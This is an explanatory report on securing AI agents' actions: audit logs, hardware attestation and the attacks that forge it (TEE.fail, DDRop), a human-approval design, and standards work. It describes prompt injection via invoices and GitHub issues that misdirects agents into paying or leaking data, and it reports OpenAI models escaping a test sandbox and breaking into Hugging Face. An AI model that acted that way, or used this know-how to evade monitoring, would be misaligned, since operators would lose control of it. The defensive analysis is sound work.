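The June version of *cMCP* claimed that no code ran before the measurement, which can't be right if the gateway does the measuring. By October, it claimed only that the gateway measures itself before it accepts any calls.

The log is a chain, in which the hash of each entry depends on all the entries before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

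Removing or changing an early entry would change the last hash, which the signed record contains. On an ordinary server, an administrator could still take the signing key and write a whole new chain. In a TEE, the administrator can't reach the key, so the log is better protected as long as nobody breaks into the gateway or extracts the chip's attestation key.

A record can be valid and still provide much weaker evidence than its reader expects, for several reasons:

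- In software mode, the gateway signs records without any hardware proof.
- On a machine with both a TPM and SEV-SNP, the automatic setting can choose the TPM, which AgenTrust rates as "medium" assurance instead of "high".
- In advisory mode, the gateway logs a forbidden call but lets it through. In silent mode, it doesn't even log that the call broke a rule.
- By default, the gateway treats an attestation as fresh for 24 hours. Someone who broke into it an hour after it started could produce false records for the rest of the day.

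The bank in the invoice example would therefore need its own rules about which hardware, mode and age to accept. It could rely on the "affirming" entry instead, but then it would have to trust the verifier behind that entry. OPAQUE hopes that verification will become a business. Imran Siddique, its chief platform officer, proposes keeping the software that creates evidence free while companies charge to vouch for the evidence. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) acknowledges that these paid services could concentrate trust again, which an open format is supposed to prevent.

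Auditors may need to read these records years after an agent acted, so the signatures must stay secure that long. *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that TRACE includes post-quantum protection from the Technology Innovation Institute. However, cMCP signs its records with Ed25519, which is not post-quantum secure.

### Calls the gateway never sees

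OPAQUE (2026) quotes its chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, as saying that companies can control what agents may do and "prove what they actually did". Siddique more modestly says that a record currently covers which tools the agent called through the gateway, the result of applying the rules to each call, and which rules the gateway had loaded. It doesn't cover the tool's own server. If the payments agent asks a tool to pay $4,800 and the tool sends $48,000, the record will correctly show that the call was allowed.

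The record might not include the amount. To protect privacy, its list of calls gives only the tool's name, the class of data and the decision. An auditor who wanted to know whom the company paid would have to ask for more detailed logs.

Mboizi notes that a record doesn't include the model's reasoning or show whether its decisions were correct, safe or legal. A false invoice from a listed supplier would still produce a valid record.

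The record also omits anything the agent did by another route. If the agent has a password for the bank's website, it can make a payment there without changing the count of tool calls. OPAQUE argues for TRACE by citing a case in which OpenAI's models, during a security test, found an unexpected way out of their restricted environment and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. If such a model had got out by a path that avoided the gateway, a TRACE record would have listed only the calls it made before and after. The operator has to block every other path, and cMCP's sandbox for this is still experimental.

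## TEE.fail and the forging of attestations

Attested key release and attested records both depend on a signing key that nobody can extract from the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and van Schaik LLC published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts such a key from an up-to-date Intel server with less than $1,000 of equipment. Anyone with the key can make a program on an unprotected computer look like any enclave and collect the secrets meant for that enclave.

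### How encrypted memory gives away a key

A processor keeps most of its working data in separate memory modules, which it reaches over a set of wires called the memory bus. In a TEE, the processor encrypts the data before sending it. In *TEE.fail*, a short account of their attack, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) trace the weakness it exploits to the move of TEEs from PCs to servers. Intel's PC version could encrypt at most 512 MB of memory. To reach a terabyte in the server version, Intel dropped the protection against altered and outdated data. The encryption also became deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

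Someone watching the bus can see when a value repeats, even though they can't decrypt it. If a program writes either "approve" or "refuse" to one address, an observer who has learned which ciphertext means "approve" can read every later decision.

Signing software can leak its key in a similar way. In ECDSA, the software picks a new secret number *k* for each signature and works through it a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to select an entry from a small table. With four bits at a time, for example, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit *k* takes 64 selections. The researchers compiled a dictionary of the encrypted entries and matched each selection against it, which gave them *k*. The private key *d* then follows from the signature (*r*, *s*) and the message's digest *h*:

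*d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r* (mod *n*)

Here *n* is a fixed public number. One signature was enough to recover the signing key. Signing code that takes the same time for every key doesn't prevent this, because the bus reveals the values themselves.

The attacker must attach a device to the server's memory and control the server's operating system to direct the right data to the module being observed. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs, gives the time needed as about 15 minutes.

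### Intel, AMD and Nvidia

The results differ by manufacturer:

| Technology | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | Extracted a key that Intel certifies for each machine, then forged attestations |
| AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 processors | Extracted a program's signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine |
| NVIDIA Confidential Computing | Passed off the attestation of a GPU in another computer as their own |

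Intel's key signs the machine's attestation keys, so the researchers could use it to sign attestation keys they had created. They forged a TDX attestation with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's verification process gave it the highest rating, "UpToDate". Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable server processors and the Xeon 6 as affected.

On AMD processors, the researchers took keys from an ordinary cryptographic library but did not report extracting the attestation key. This still endangers a company that signs payments inside a TEE, since the payment key is one of the keys in memory. The Nvidia attack relied on forging the main processor's attestation. The researchers could then present a genuine GPU attestation beside it while running the workload with no protection, so they didn't need to extract anything from a GPU.

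Two related attacks had appeared a few weeks earlier, both on servers with older DDR4 memory. WireTap, by a group that overlaps with TEE.fail's, was the first to use this kind of observation to extract attestation keys from Intel SGX. Battering RAM let an attacker alter protected memory as well as read it, using a device that costs under 50 euros according to KU Leuven, where some of its inventors work. TEE.fail extended key extraction to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and to TDX.

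### A stolen payment key with the company's server untouched

Suppose the company in the invoice example runs its policy service on a rented Intel TDX server. AWS KMS doesn't accept TDX attestations, so a separate key broker holds the payment key and releases it to software with the policy service's measurement. An attack could go like this:

1. The attacker buys a second-hand server with a suitable Intel processor and extracts its certified key at home.
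2. They find out the policy service's measurement, which is usually not a secret.
3. They write an attestation containing that measurement and a temporary public key of their own, and sign it.
4. They send it to the broker, using a stolen credential if the broker requires one.
5. The broker finds a valid signature, a genuine Intel certificate and the right measurement. It encrypts the payment key with the attacker's public key and sends it.

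The attacker now has a copy of the payment key and can sign orders anywhere. The policy service enforced the $5,000 limit, and the attacker can now bypass that service, so only limits that the bank enforces still apply. In the broker's log, the key's release to the attacker looks like any other release to approved software.

The attacker never touches the company's server, so guards, cameras and a locked rack don't prevent the attack. The broker accepts any genuine Intel machine, including one in the attacker's possession. An attested guardrail or a signed record of an agent's actions on Intel hardware has the same weakness if whoever checks it accepts every certified machine.

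An attacker who can reach the company's own server could extract the payment key as the policy service signs with it, without needing to forge anything. Chuang and colleagues carried out a similar attack on Secret, a blockchain network that keeps contracts private. They read one machine's private key directly from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key that all the network's validators share.

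### Who can open the server

In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said its memory encryption was never meant to withstand such physical attacks, and pointed to a paper it had published in 2021. It doesn't plan to list either attack as a vulnerability, and it took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, for the same reason.

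Both companies had disclosed the exclusion beforehand, but whether it is reasonable depends on whom the user wanted to keep out. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEEs as separating the party that runs a chip from the party that secures it and the party that controls the data. The party that runs the chip usually has physical access to it.

| Location | People with physical access | Did the user mean to exclude them? |
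|---|---|---|
| Large public cloud | Some of the provider's technicians and contractors | Yes, if the TEE is meant to protect against the provider |
| Rented server at a small host | The host's staff, and perhaps other customers in the same room | Usually |
| The company's office | Its administrators, cleaners and visitors | Yes, if the TEE is meant to restrain administrators |
| A machine owned by an agent's developer | The developer | Yes |

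Excluding physical attacks is easiest to accept in a large public cloud. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. An attacker would have to get equipment past these controls, install it on a running server and retrieve the results, and several people would probably know. Most cloud customers worry more about a remote intruder or a curious administrator, neither of whom could use a physical attack without also getting into the building.

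But *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists other ways to reach a server: insiders, tampering during delivery, and governments that compel a provider to give them access. A company that uses a TEE because it fears a foreign government's demands on its cloud provider can't treat physical access as a remote possibility.

In the last row of the table, the exclusion removes the whole guarantee. Users of an attested guardrail want proof because they don't trust the developer, but a developer who owns the server can open it at any time. The same applies if the invoice company keeps the policy service in its office and the bank relies on the attestation so that it doesn't have to trust the company.

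*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), which AMD published in August, provides fixes for an attack on AMD's security processor that requires physical access, even though it repeats that such attacks fall outside the company's threat model. That flaw could be fixed in firmware, but Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change how its existing processors encrypt memory.

### The attacks of 2026

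DDRop, published in September 2026, uses a device built from $159 of parts to make the memory silently discard chosen writes, leaving the old data in place. The processor cannot check whether data is current, so it keeps using the old version. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that this was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas TEE.fail could only read data. The attacker needs one brief visit to install the device and does the rest in software.

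On TDX, the researchers started their own virtual machine, running software of their choice, and used discarded writes to gain access to the record of its measurement. They replaced that measurement with an approved one, and Intel's genuine firmware signed it. The legitimate signer thus certifies something false, as the verifier did in the KelpDAO theft, and no key leaves the machine.

Intel had suggested a stronger memory mode, cryptographic integrity, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It is only a partial defence against DDRop. It stops the attacker from switching someone else's virtual machine into debug mode and copying its memory, but the attacker can still forge the measurement of their own machine. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD is more limited and that both companies again put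 the attack outside their threat models.

Other attacks published in 2026 need no physical access, so the vendors can't exclude them on that ground. Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked in April. A cloud host controls the firmware that starts a server, and with a malicious version it can prevent AMD's security processor from setting up the table that records who owns each part of memory, even though the processor reports success. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attack worked every time and let the host read a customer's protected memory or forge attestations. In September, *Mior* (2026) showed that an attacker can get the same result by diverting the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls.

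StackWarp, an attack from January 2026, lets the host interfere with a program running inside an AMD virtual machine. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) explains that one faulty signature produced this way can reveal an RSA private key. AMD released microcode fixes for most of the affected server processors in 2025.

### Updating the platform and revoking keys

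AMD recovers from software flaws by tying a machine's attestation key to its firmware version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how this works. Each chip has a secret root value, *S*₂₅₅, and its boot code hashes it repeatedly:

*S*ᵢ₋₁ = *H*(*S*ᵢ)

Firmware at version *v* gets a key derived from *S*ᵥ. It can calculate the values for older versions, but it would have to reverse the hash to get those for newer ones. If attackers take over version 4 and AMD fixes the flaw in version 5, the attackers can't sign as version 5. A broker that requires version 5 or later is then safe from them.

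AMD responded to Fabricked by releasing new firmware for its main server processors in November and December 2025, before the public disclosure. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives the lowest version that a verifier should accept for each processor line. A broker that doesn't enforce these minimums would continue to release keys to unfixed machines.

Shen and Qin showed that the scheme fails on Milan, the first AMD server generation with SEV-SNP. Using only software, they installed old firmware with a known flaw, took control of the security processor and extracted the root value. They could use it to calculate the key for every firmware version, including future ones.

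AMD's response is hard to accept. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the first stage of the attack a legacy problem, impossible since a 2021 firmware update, and AMD told the researchers that the second stage needed no action because it depends on the first. But SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a host that controls the server's firmware, and such a host can reinstall the old version. AMD introduced the versioned keys to make such rollbacks harmless. The safest response for a relying party is to refuse attestations from Milan processors, or at least from any whose history it doesn't know.

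New versions don't help against the physical attacks on Intel. TEE.fail took its key from a machine with the highest rating, and an attacker could extract a replacement key from the same machine. Revoking the stolen key blocks only that key, and the attacker can buy another server. Revocation also depends on somebody noticing the theft. A forged attestation carries a valid signature, so the best clue, as in the Storm-0558 case, is a mismatch with the owner's records. For example, if the policy service restarted once last month but the broker released the payment key twice, somebody should find out why.

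### Proving where a machine is

A simple improvement is for the broker to accept only machines on an approved list. Intel's certificates identify the individual platform, so a key extracted from an attacker's own machine would fail the check even though Intel certified it. The attacker would then need physical access to one of the listed servers. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such lists or location checks. If the invoice company owns two servers, someone can maintain its list by hand.

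A cloud customer often doesn't know which physical machine it will get, so it needs a signed statement from the provider that the machine is in the provider's data centre. The Ritual engineer found that Microsoft's Azure signs an equivalent statement for its confidential virtual machines. Google's standard confidential virtual machines had no such signature, though Google was reportedly working on one. Google also publishes the firmware, so the engineer could run it at home and produce an attestation that looked like one from a Google data centre.

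Two projects aim to supply the missing evidence. Under Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, an operator would sign the identifier of each machine it controls, and resetting a machine would give it a new identifier and invalidate old endorsements. The tools had not been released when the engineer wrote. Proof of Cloud, an alliance of TEE projects, relies for now on people visiting the hardware to confirm who controls it, which is slow. The research paper *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes an automatic method that links the protected virtual machine to a TPM certified by the cloud provider.

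Any of these adds the operator or the witnesses to the trusted computing base. The user must trust the provider's word on who can physically access the server. That may be acceptable to a company worried about outsiders, but not to one worried about the provider.

A location check can also succeed for one machine while the secret goes to another. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a way to open an encrypted connection to a TEE. An attacker can divert the connection to a compromised machine while the client verifies a legitimate one. The researchers tested seven methods of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

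### Two kinds of hardware, and less to steal

A company could require attestations from both an Intel and an AMD machine before it pays. This helps against a flaw in one maker's firmware, but less against a technician who attaches a device to the memory bus, because both makers use deterministic encryption and neither checks that memory is current. The two machines would therefore have to be in different buildings, under different operators.

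The Ritual engineer points out that adding operators makes a system's results more reliable, since one honest operator can expose a wrong answer, but makes a shared secret less safe, since any operator can leak it. With threshold signing, each machine would hold only a share of the payment key, so a thief would have to break into both machines.

Secret Network had the worst arrangement because every validator held the same master key, so an attacker who broke into one machine could get everything the key protected. Companies can limit the damage from such a breach by giving each machine its own key, which the relying party accepts only for certain requests, such as payments under $5,000 to suppliers on an approved list.

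Better still, the key service could keep the payment key in an HSM and sign orders for attested software instead of releasing the key to it. Someone with a forged attestation could still get bad orders signed, but only until the company cut them off. AWS KMS doesn't offer this, so the company would need another key service or its own.

### Why these attacks do not reach Nitro

None of these attacks produces a false attestation from a Nitro enclave. The Intel and AMD attacks produce signatures that chain to Intel or AMD, but KMS accepts a Nitro document only if AWS signed it. The garage attack also fails at the first step, because nobody can buy a Nitro server and extract its attestation key at home.

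This doesn't make Nitro stronger against someone who can open the server. The Ritual engineer notes that Nitro lacks the kind of memory encryption Intel and AMD use and doesn't protect against an AWS insider with physical access. Such a person might read the payment key from memory without any of TEE.fail's deductions. The lack of published attacks isn't strong evidence of Nitro's security either, since researchers can take Intel and AMD servers apart in their own laboratories but have to test Nitro from the outside.

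Nitro is probably the better choice today for the invoice company, which already trusts AWS with its KMS key. It would be the wrong choice for a company that adopted a TEE to keep AWS out. An Intel or AMD machine in an AWS data centre would protect that company only as long as nobody with access to the building attacked the machine.

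## Agent Authenticator, a design combining hardware keys, attestation and human approval

A hardware keystore stops an agent's key from being copied, and attestation identifies the software that uses it. Neither gives the bank in the invoice example evidence of who allowed the agent to pay. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, November 2026) proposes a design that adds a person's signature to both. Ganesan, an independent researcher, has not built the system and offers an informal security analysis without measurements or formal proofs.

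### Passkeys adapted for a program

Agent Authenticator is modeled on the passkey, a replacement for passwords. A phone or laptop creates a separate key pair for each website and usually keeps the private key in secure hardware. The browser selects the key that matches the site, so a fake bank page can't obtain a signature that works at the real bank. An agent can't use passkeys on its own, because each signature requires a person to do something, such as scan a fingerprint.

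Most agents now use much weaker authentication. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for giving programs limited access that expires.

In the Agent Authenticator design, the agent has a different key for each service. One key might work only with the company's bank and another only with its accounting software.

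A daemon, a background program, holds these keys in secure hardware and does all the signing. It runs outside the agent's user account or sandbox. Ganesan treats the model and every program it starts as untrusted, so they can request signatures but never hold a key.

The runtime, the software that launches the agent and controls its network connections, reads the destination of each request from the live encrypted connection. The model can't change the destination the runtime reads. If hidden text in an invoice sends the agent to a lookalike bank site, the daemon has no key for that address.

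Before the agent can use its bank key, a person has to sign a mandate. This names the agent's key, the services and actions it may use, the actions that need fresh approval, the lowest acceptable level of key protection and an expiry date. The company's finance manager might let the agent pay listed suppliers up to $5,000 until the end of the year, but require approval whenever a supplier's account number changes. The manager reads the mandate in plain language and signs it with their own passkey. A passkey normally signs a random challenge from a website, and here the challenge is the mandate's hash:

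challenge = *H*(mandate)

Existing passkey devices therefore need no changes.

When an action needs fresh approval, the daemon sends a summary of it to the manager's phone. The manager's passkey then signs a hash of the complete request, including the bank's one-time challenge, so nobody can reuse the approval for another payment.

### A $4,800 payment under a mandate

A routine payment would go like this:

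1. The agent reads the invoice and asks to pay $4,800.
2. The runtime connects to the bank, gets a one-time challenge, and gives the daemon the challenge and the bank's address.
3. The daemon checks the request against the mandate and signs it.
4. The bank checks the signature, the challenge, the mandate and the level of key protection. It then issues a short-lived access token that works only with the agent's key.
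5. The agent uses the token to make the payment.

The bank should write the payee and the amount into the token. If the token covered payments in general, a hijacked agent could request one payment and make another.

Each signed request also contains a counter that must increase with every request. If a thief copied the key and used it, the thief and the real agent would sooner or later send numbers out of order, and the bank would revoke the key. The bank can detect some uses of a copied key this way, though possibly only after the thief's first payment. The counter doesn't help the bank detect a thief who gets the daemon to sign requests, because the daemon keeps the numbers in order.

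The daemon keeps a hash-chained log of every request it signs or refuses. Each request to the bank includes the latest hash, so if an administrator rewrote the log, it would no longer match the bank's copy.

Supplier lists are as awkward here as they are for an enclave. If the list is part of the mandate, the manager has to sign a new mandate for every new supplier, and if it is kept elsewhere, it needs its own protection. Ganesan also acknowledges that an attacker can still use injected text to misuse any service the mandate permits, so a false invoice from a listed supplier could be paid without the manager being asked to approve it.

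### Four levels of key protection

Attestations from Apple, AMD, AWS and others have different formats, and few banks would want to interpret them all. In Ganesan's design, a verifier reduces them to four assurance levels.

| Level | Where the agent's key is | What the bank can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | In software | Malware on the machine may have copied the key |
| AL1 | In an operating system's keystore without separate hardware, or with only a cloud provider's identity for the program | Copying may be harder, but no dedicated hardware prevents it |
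| AL2 | In dedicated hardware, such as a TPM or Apple's Secure Enclave | The key is hard to copy, but an intruder may be able to use it |
| AL3 | In a TEE that also isolates the agent's code | The key is hard to copy, and the runtime matches a known measurement |

With a common scale, the bank can write one rule for every kind of machine, such as "new payees require AL2 and human approval". If someone finds a flaw in one maker's chips, the verifier can lower the level of those chips for every service at once. Sending only the level also makes it harder for services to track a machine through its attestations.

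However, a single number leaves out important differences. AL3 covers AWS Nitro, AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, although TEE.fail forged attestations only for Intel's technology. The level also omits the machine's identity, so the bank couldn't check the machine against a list of approved ones. A TPM in a locked office has a lower level than a TEE on a stranger's server but could be safer.

The levels are based on how hard a key is to copy and don't account for misuse. With a real TPM, the key in Sambrook and Sovio's experiments would have reached AL2, but hijacked agents would still have got the wrong files signed.

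### What "blocked" and "contained" mean

Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked three of five incidents from 2025 and 2026 and contained the other two. He describes these judgements as qualitative, and he chose the incidents himself and knew how each attack worked.

One "contained" case involved an agent connected to GitHub. An attacker posted a malicious issue in a public repository, and the agent read it, copied data from the user's private repositories and published it in a public pull request. The agent could do this because a single token gave it access to everything the user could reach. Under Ganesan's design, the mandate would list the repositories the agent may use, and the daemon would not sign for any others. The attack could still mislead the agent, and a mandate that listed both the public repository and a private one could still allow a leak between them.

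Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm packages, is rated "blocked". It stole developers' npm and GitHub tokens and used them to publish infected versions of packages the victims maintained. With Agent Authenticator, a stolen credential wouldn't work on another machine, and a person would have to approve each publication. That should stop the worm from spreading automatically. But a modified version could add itself to a project's files and wait for the maintainer to approve the next genuine release. The approval prompt would show the right package, so the maintainer would have little reason to refuse.

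The verdict also depends on developers keeping no older tokens on the same machine. So does the "blocked" verdict for the s1ngularity malware, which searched the disk for any credentials.

### What the design excludes

The threat model includes attackers who plant text, run malicious code under the agent's user account, operate hostile servers or tamper with the software image of a cloud machine. Ganesan excludes four other threats:

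- *A compromised identity provider.* The bank checks the agent's signature itself, so a forged login token like those of Storm-0558 would not be enough to make a payment. But if the bank relied on the same login to register passkeys, an attacker could log in as the manager, register their own passkey and sign a new mandate.
- *An administrator on the agent's machine.* They could alter the runtime so that it reported a false destination, or send the daemon their own requests.
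- *Physical attacks on secure hardware.* A thief who extracted the agent's key could sign without the daemon, though not fake the manager's approval.
- *An approver who knowingly approves something harmful.* The design depends on that person's judgement for every action that needs approval.

Carelessness isn't on the list. Ganesan treats approval fatigue as an open problem that needs user studies.

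The check on which program is requesting a signature is also weaker than the protection of the key. A TPM can't identify which program made a request, and most desktop operating systems can't attest to it. The daemon therefore signs only for processes it launched and their descendants. It identifies these from the operating system's record of which process started which, and an administrator can defeat this check.

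Even with an accurate record, if a coding agent installs an infected package, the daemon would accept the package's installation script because the script is a descendant of the agent. Only the mandate and the approval rules would then restrict the script. Ganesan suggests running agents in small virtual machines with their own attestation, which would separate them from other programs on the computer but not from a script they run themselves.

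### What Bybit's signers saw

On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in a transaction that its own staff had approved. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes the transaction as a supposedly routine transfer from an offline "cold" wallet to one connected to the internet. Bybit used Safe{Wallet}, an outside service that collects several people's signatures before a transaction proceeds. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that at least three people had to sign. The signers used hardware wallets, which keep private keys inside a separate device.

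The attackers, whom researchers linked to North Korea's Lazarus Group, changed what the signers saw. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that Sygnia, a security firm Bybit hired, found that the attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer and used it to insert a script aimed at Bybit. CTech's *Israeli cyber firm Sygnia cracks Bybit hack, revealing flaw behind $1.5B theft* identifies the script as malicious JavaScript in Safe's system. The signers believed they were approving a normal transfer, but their signatures gave the attackers control of the cold wallet. Rivas and colleagues report that the wallet lost 401,347 ether, most of the stolen assets.

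DL News quotes Sygnia as finding no compromise of Bybit's infrastructure, and a second firm, Verichains, reached the same conclusion. Bybit said this reaffirmed the integrity of its infrastructure. That may be true of its servers, but the signers relied on Safe's web page to learn what they were signing, so the page, the system that delivered it and the developer's computer were all part of the trusted computing base for Bybit's money.

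Adding more signers would not have helped if they had all used the same page. A hardware wallet has its own screen, but for a complicated transaction it may show only a hash or data that few people can interpret. The signers needed a second description of the transaction, produced by software that the attackers didn't control.

Agent Authenticator has a similar weak point. An ordinary passkey prompt shows the name of a website and perhaps an account, but not the payment that the hash represents, so the manager has to rely on the summary that the daemon prepares and an app on the phone displays. If an attacker altered either program, the manager could read "$4,800 to your usual supplier" while signing a payment to someone else. The bank would still receive a valid signature as evidence of human approval.

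Ganesan's exclusions cover a dishonest approver but not an honest one whose screen shows false information. None of his four types of attacker compromises the supplier of the approval app, as the attackers did with Safe.

If the phone received the complete request and the app produced both the summary and the hash from it, an attacker who controlled only the daemon could no longer show the manager one payment and obtain a signature on another. The bank could also display the payee and amount in its own app, so that the manager would rely on the bank's software for the display instead of the company's. Even when the display is correct, an account number that matches a fraudulent invoice will look right unless the manager checks it against earlier payments or calls the supplier.

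### Agent identity at the IETF

Ganesan designed Agent Authenticator to work with existing systems such as OAuth, MCP and Git, so its prospects depend partly on what standards bodies ask services to support. Those bodies' work on agents is still at an early stage.

The closest IETF document, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, began as a draft by engineers at companies including AWS, Okta and OpenAI. In it, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) treat an agent as a workload, a running program that needs its own identifier and short-lived credentials. Like Ganesan, they forbid giving the language model access to those credentials. They consider hardware protection for keys useful but optional, and let each operator choose what evidence to require about a machine.

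They also say that the server that issues access tokens has to authorise the action, for example after sending a prompt to the user's phone, and that a click in the agent's own interface is not enough. Server authorisation would stop a hijacked agent from inventing an approval, but the user would still depend on the prompt being accurate.

At a July meeting of the IETF's workload identity group, WIMSE, several people supported the draft and one objected that it conflated definitions, according to the IETF's notes. By 9 September the group had adopted the draft, and a working-group version called AIMS had replaced Kasselman and colleagues' original. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the document, not that the IETF has approved it as a standard.

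The parts that Agent Authenticator adds are further behind in standardisation. At the same July meeting, a participant objected that a proposal for carrying attestations in web requests needed to tie them to the session. A proposal to let verifiers check human authorisation was on the agenda, but its presenter didn't appear. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes agent identification as a recurring theme at the IETF's next meeting, in San Francisco.

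Another individual draft, *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), shows how such standards could concentrate trust in a new key. Carleton, who works at Anthropic, adapts AIMS for platforms that host many agents for each customer. A service decides once to trust a customer's issuer on the platform, and the issuer then signs a grant for each agent. This avoids registering every agent separately, but anyone who stole the issuer's key could sign grants in the name of any of that customer's agents.

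### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST began its own project on 5 February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and took comments until 2 April. It asked, among other things, whether an agent's identity should be tied to specific hardware.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, replied to a separate NIST request about agent security. Its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) recommends keeping agents' credentials in HSMs, TPMs or enclaves where available, and letting most access tokens expire within minutes. The foundation's members had seen agents using tokens that lasted four months. They had also seen private equity firms' AI assistants log in with the partners' own credentials, so no one could tell from the logs whether a person or an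 agent had acted.

An April survey by Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, found that no single standard covered an agent's identity from creation to retirement. They rated the NIST paper "directional" because it gave no guidance on implementation.

NIST followed the concept paper with ten design principles on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the paper had drawn more than 600 responses. The principles call for each agent to have its own identity, for access that is temporary and revocable, for human involvement when the stakes are higher, and for a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter. Agent Authenticator aims to meet all of these, but NIST has not endorsed it and acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle.

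NIST plans demonstrations with commercially available products, followed by a practice guide with example systems. The project page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gives its status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.)
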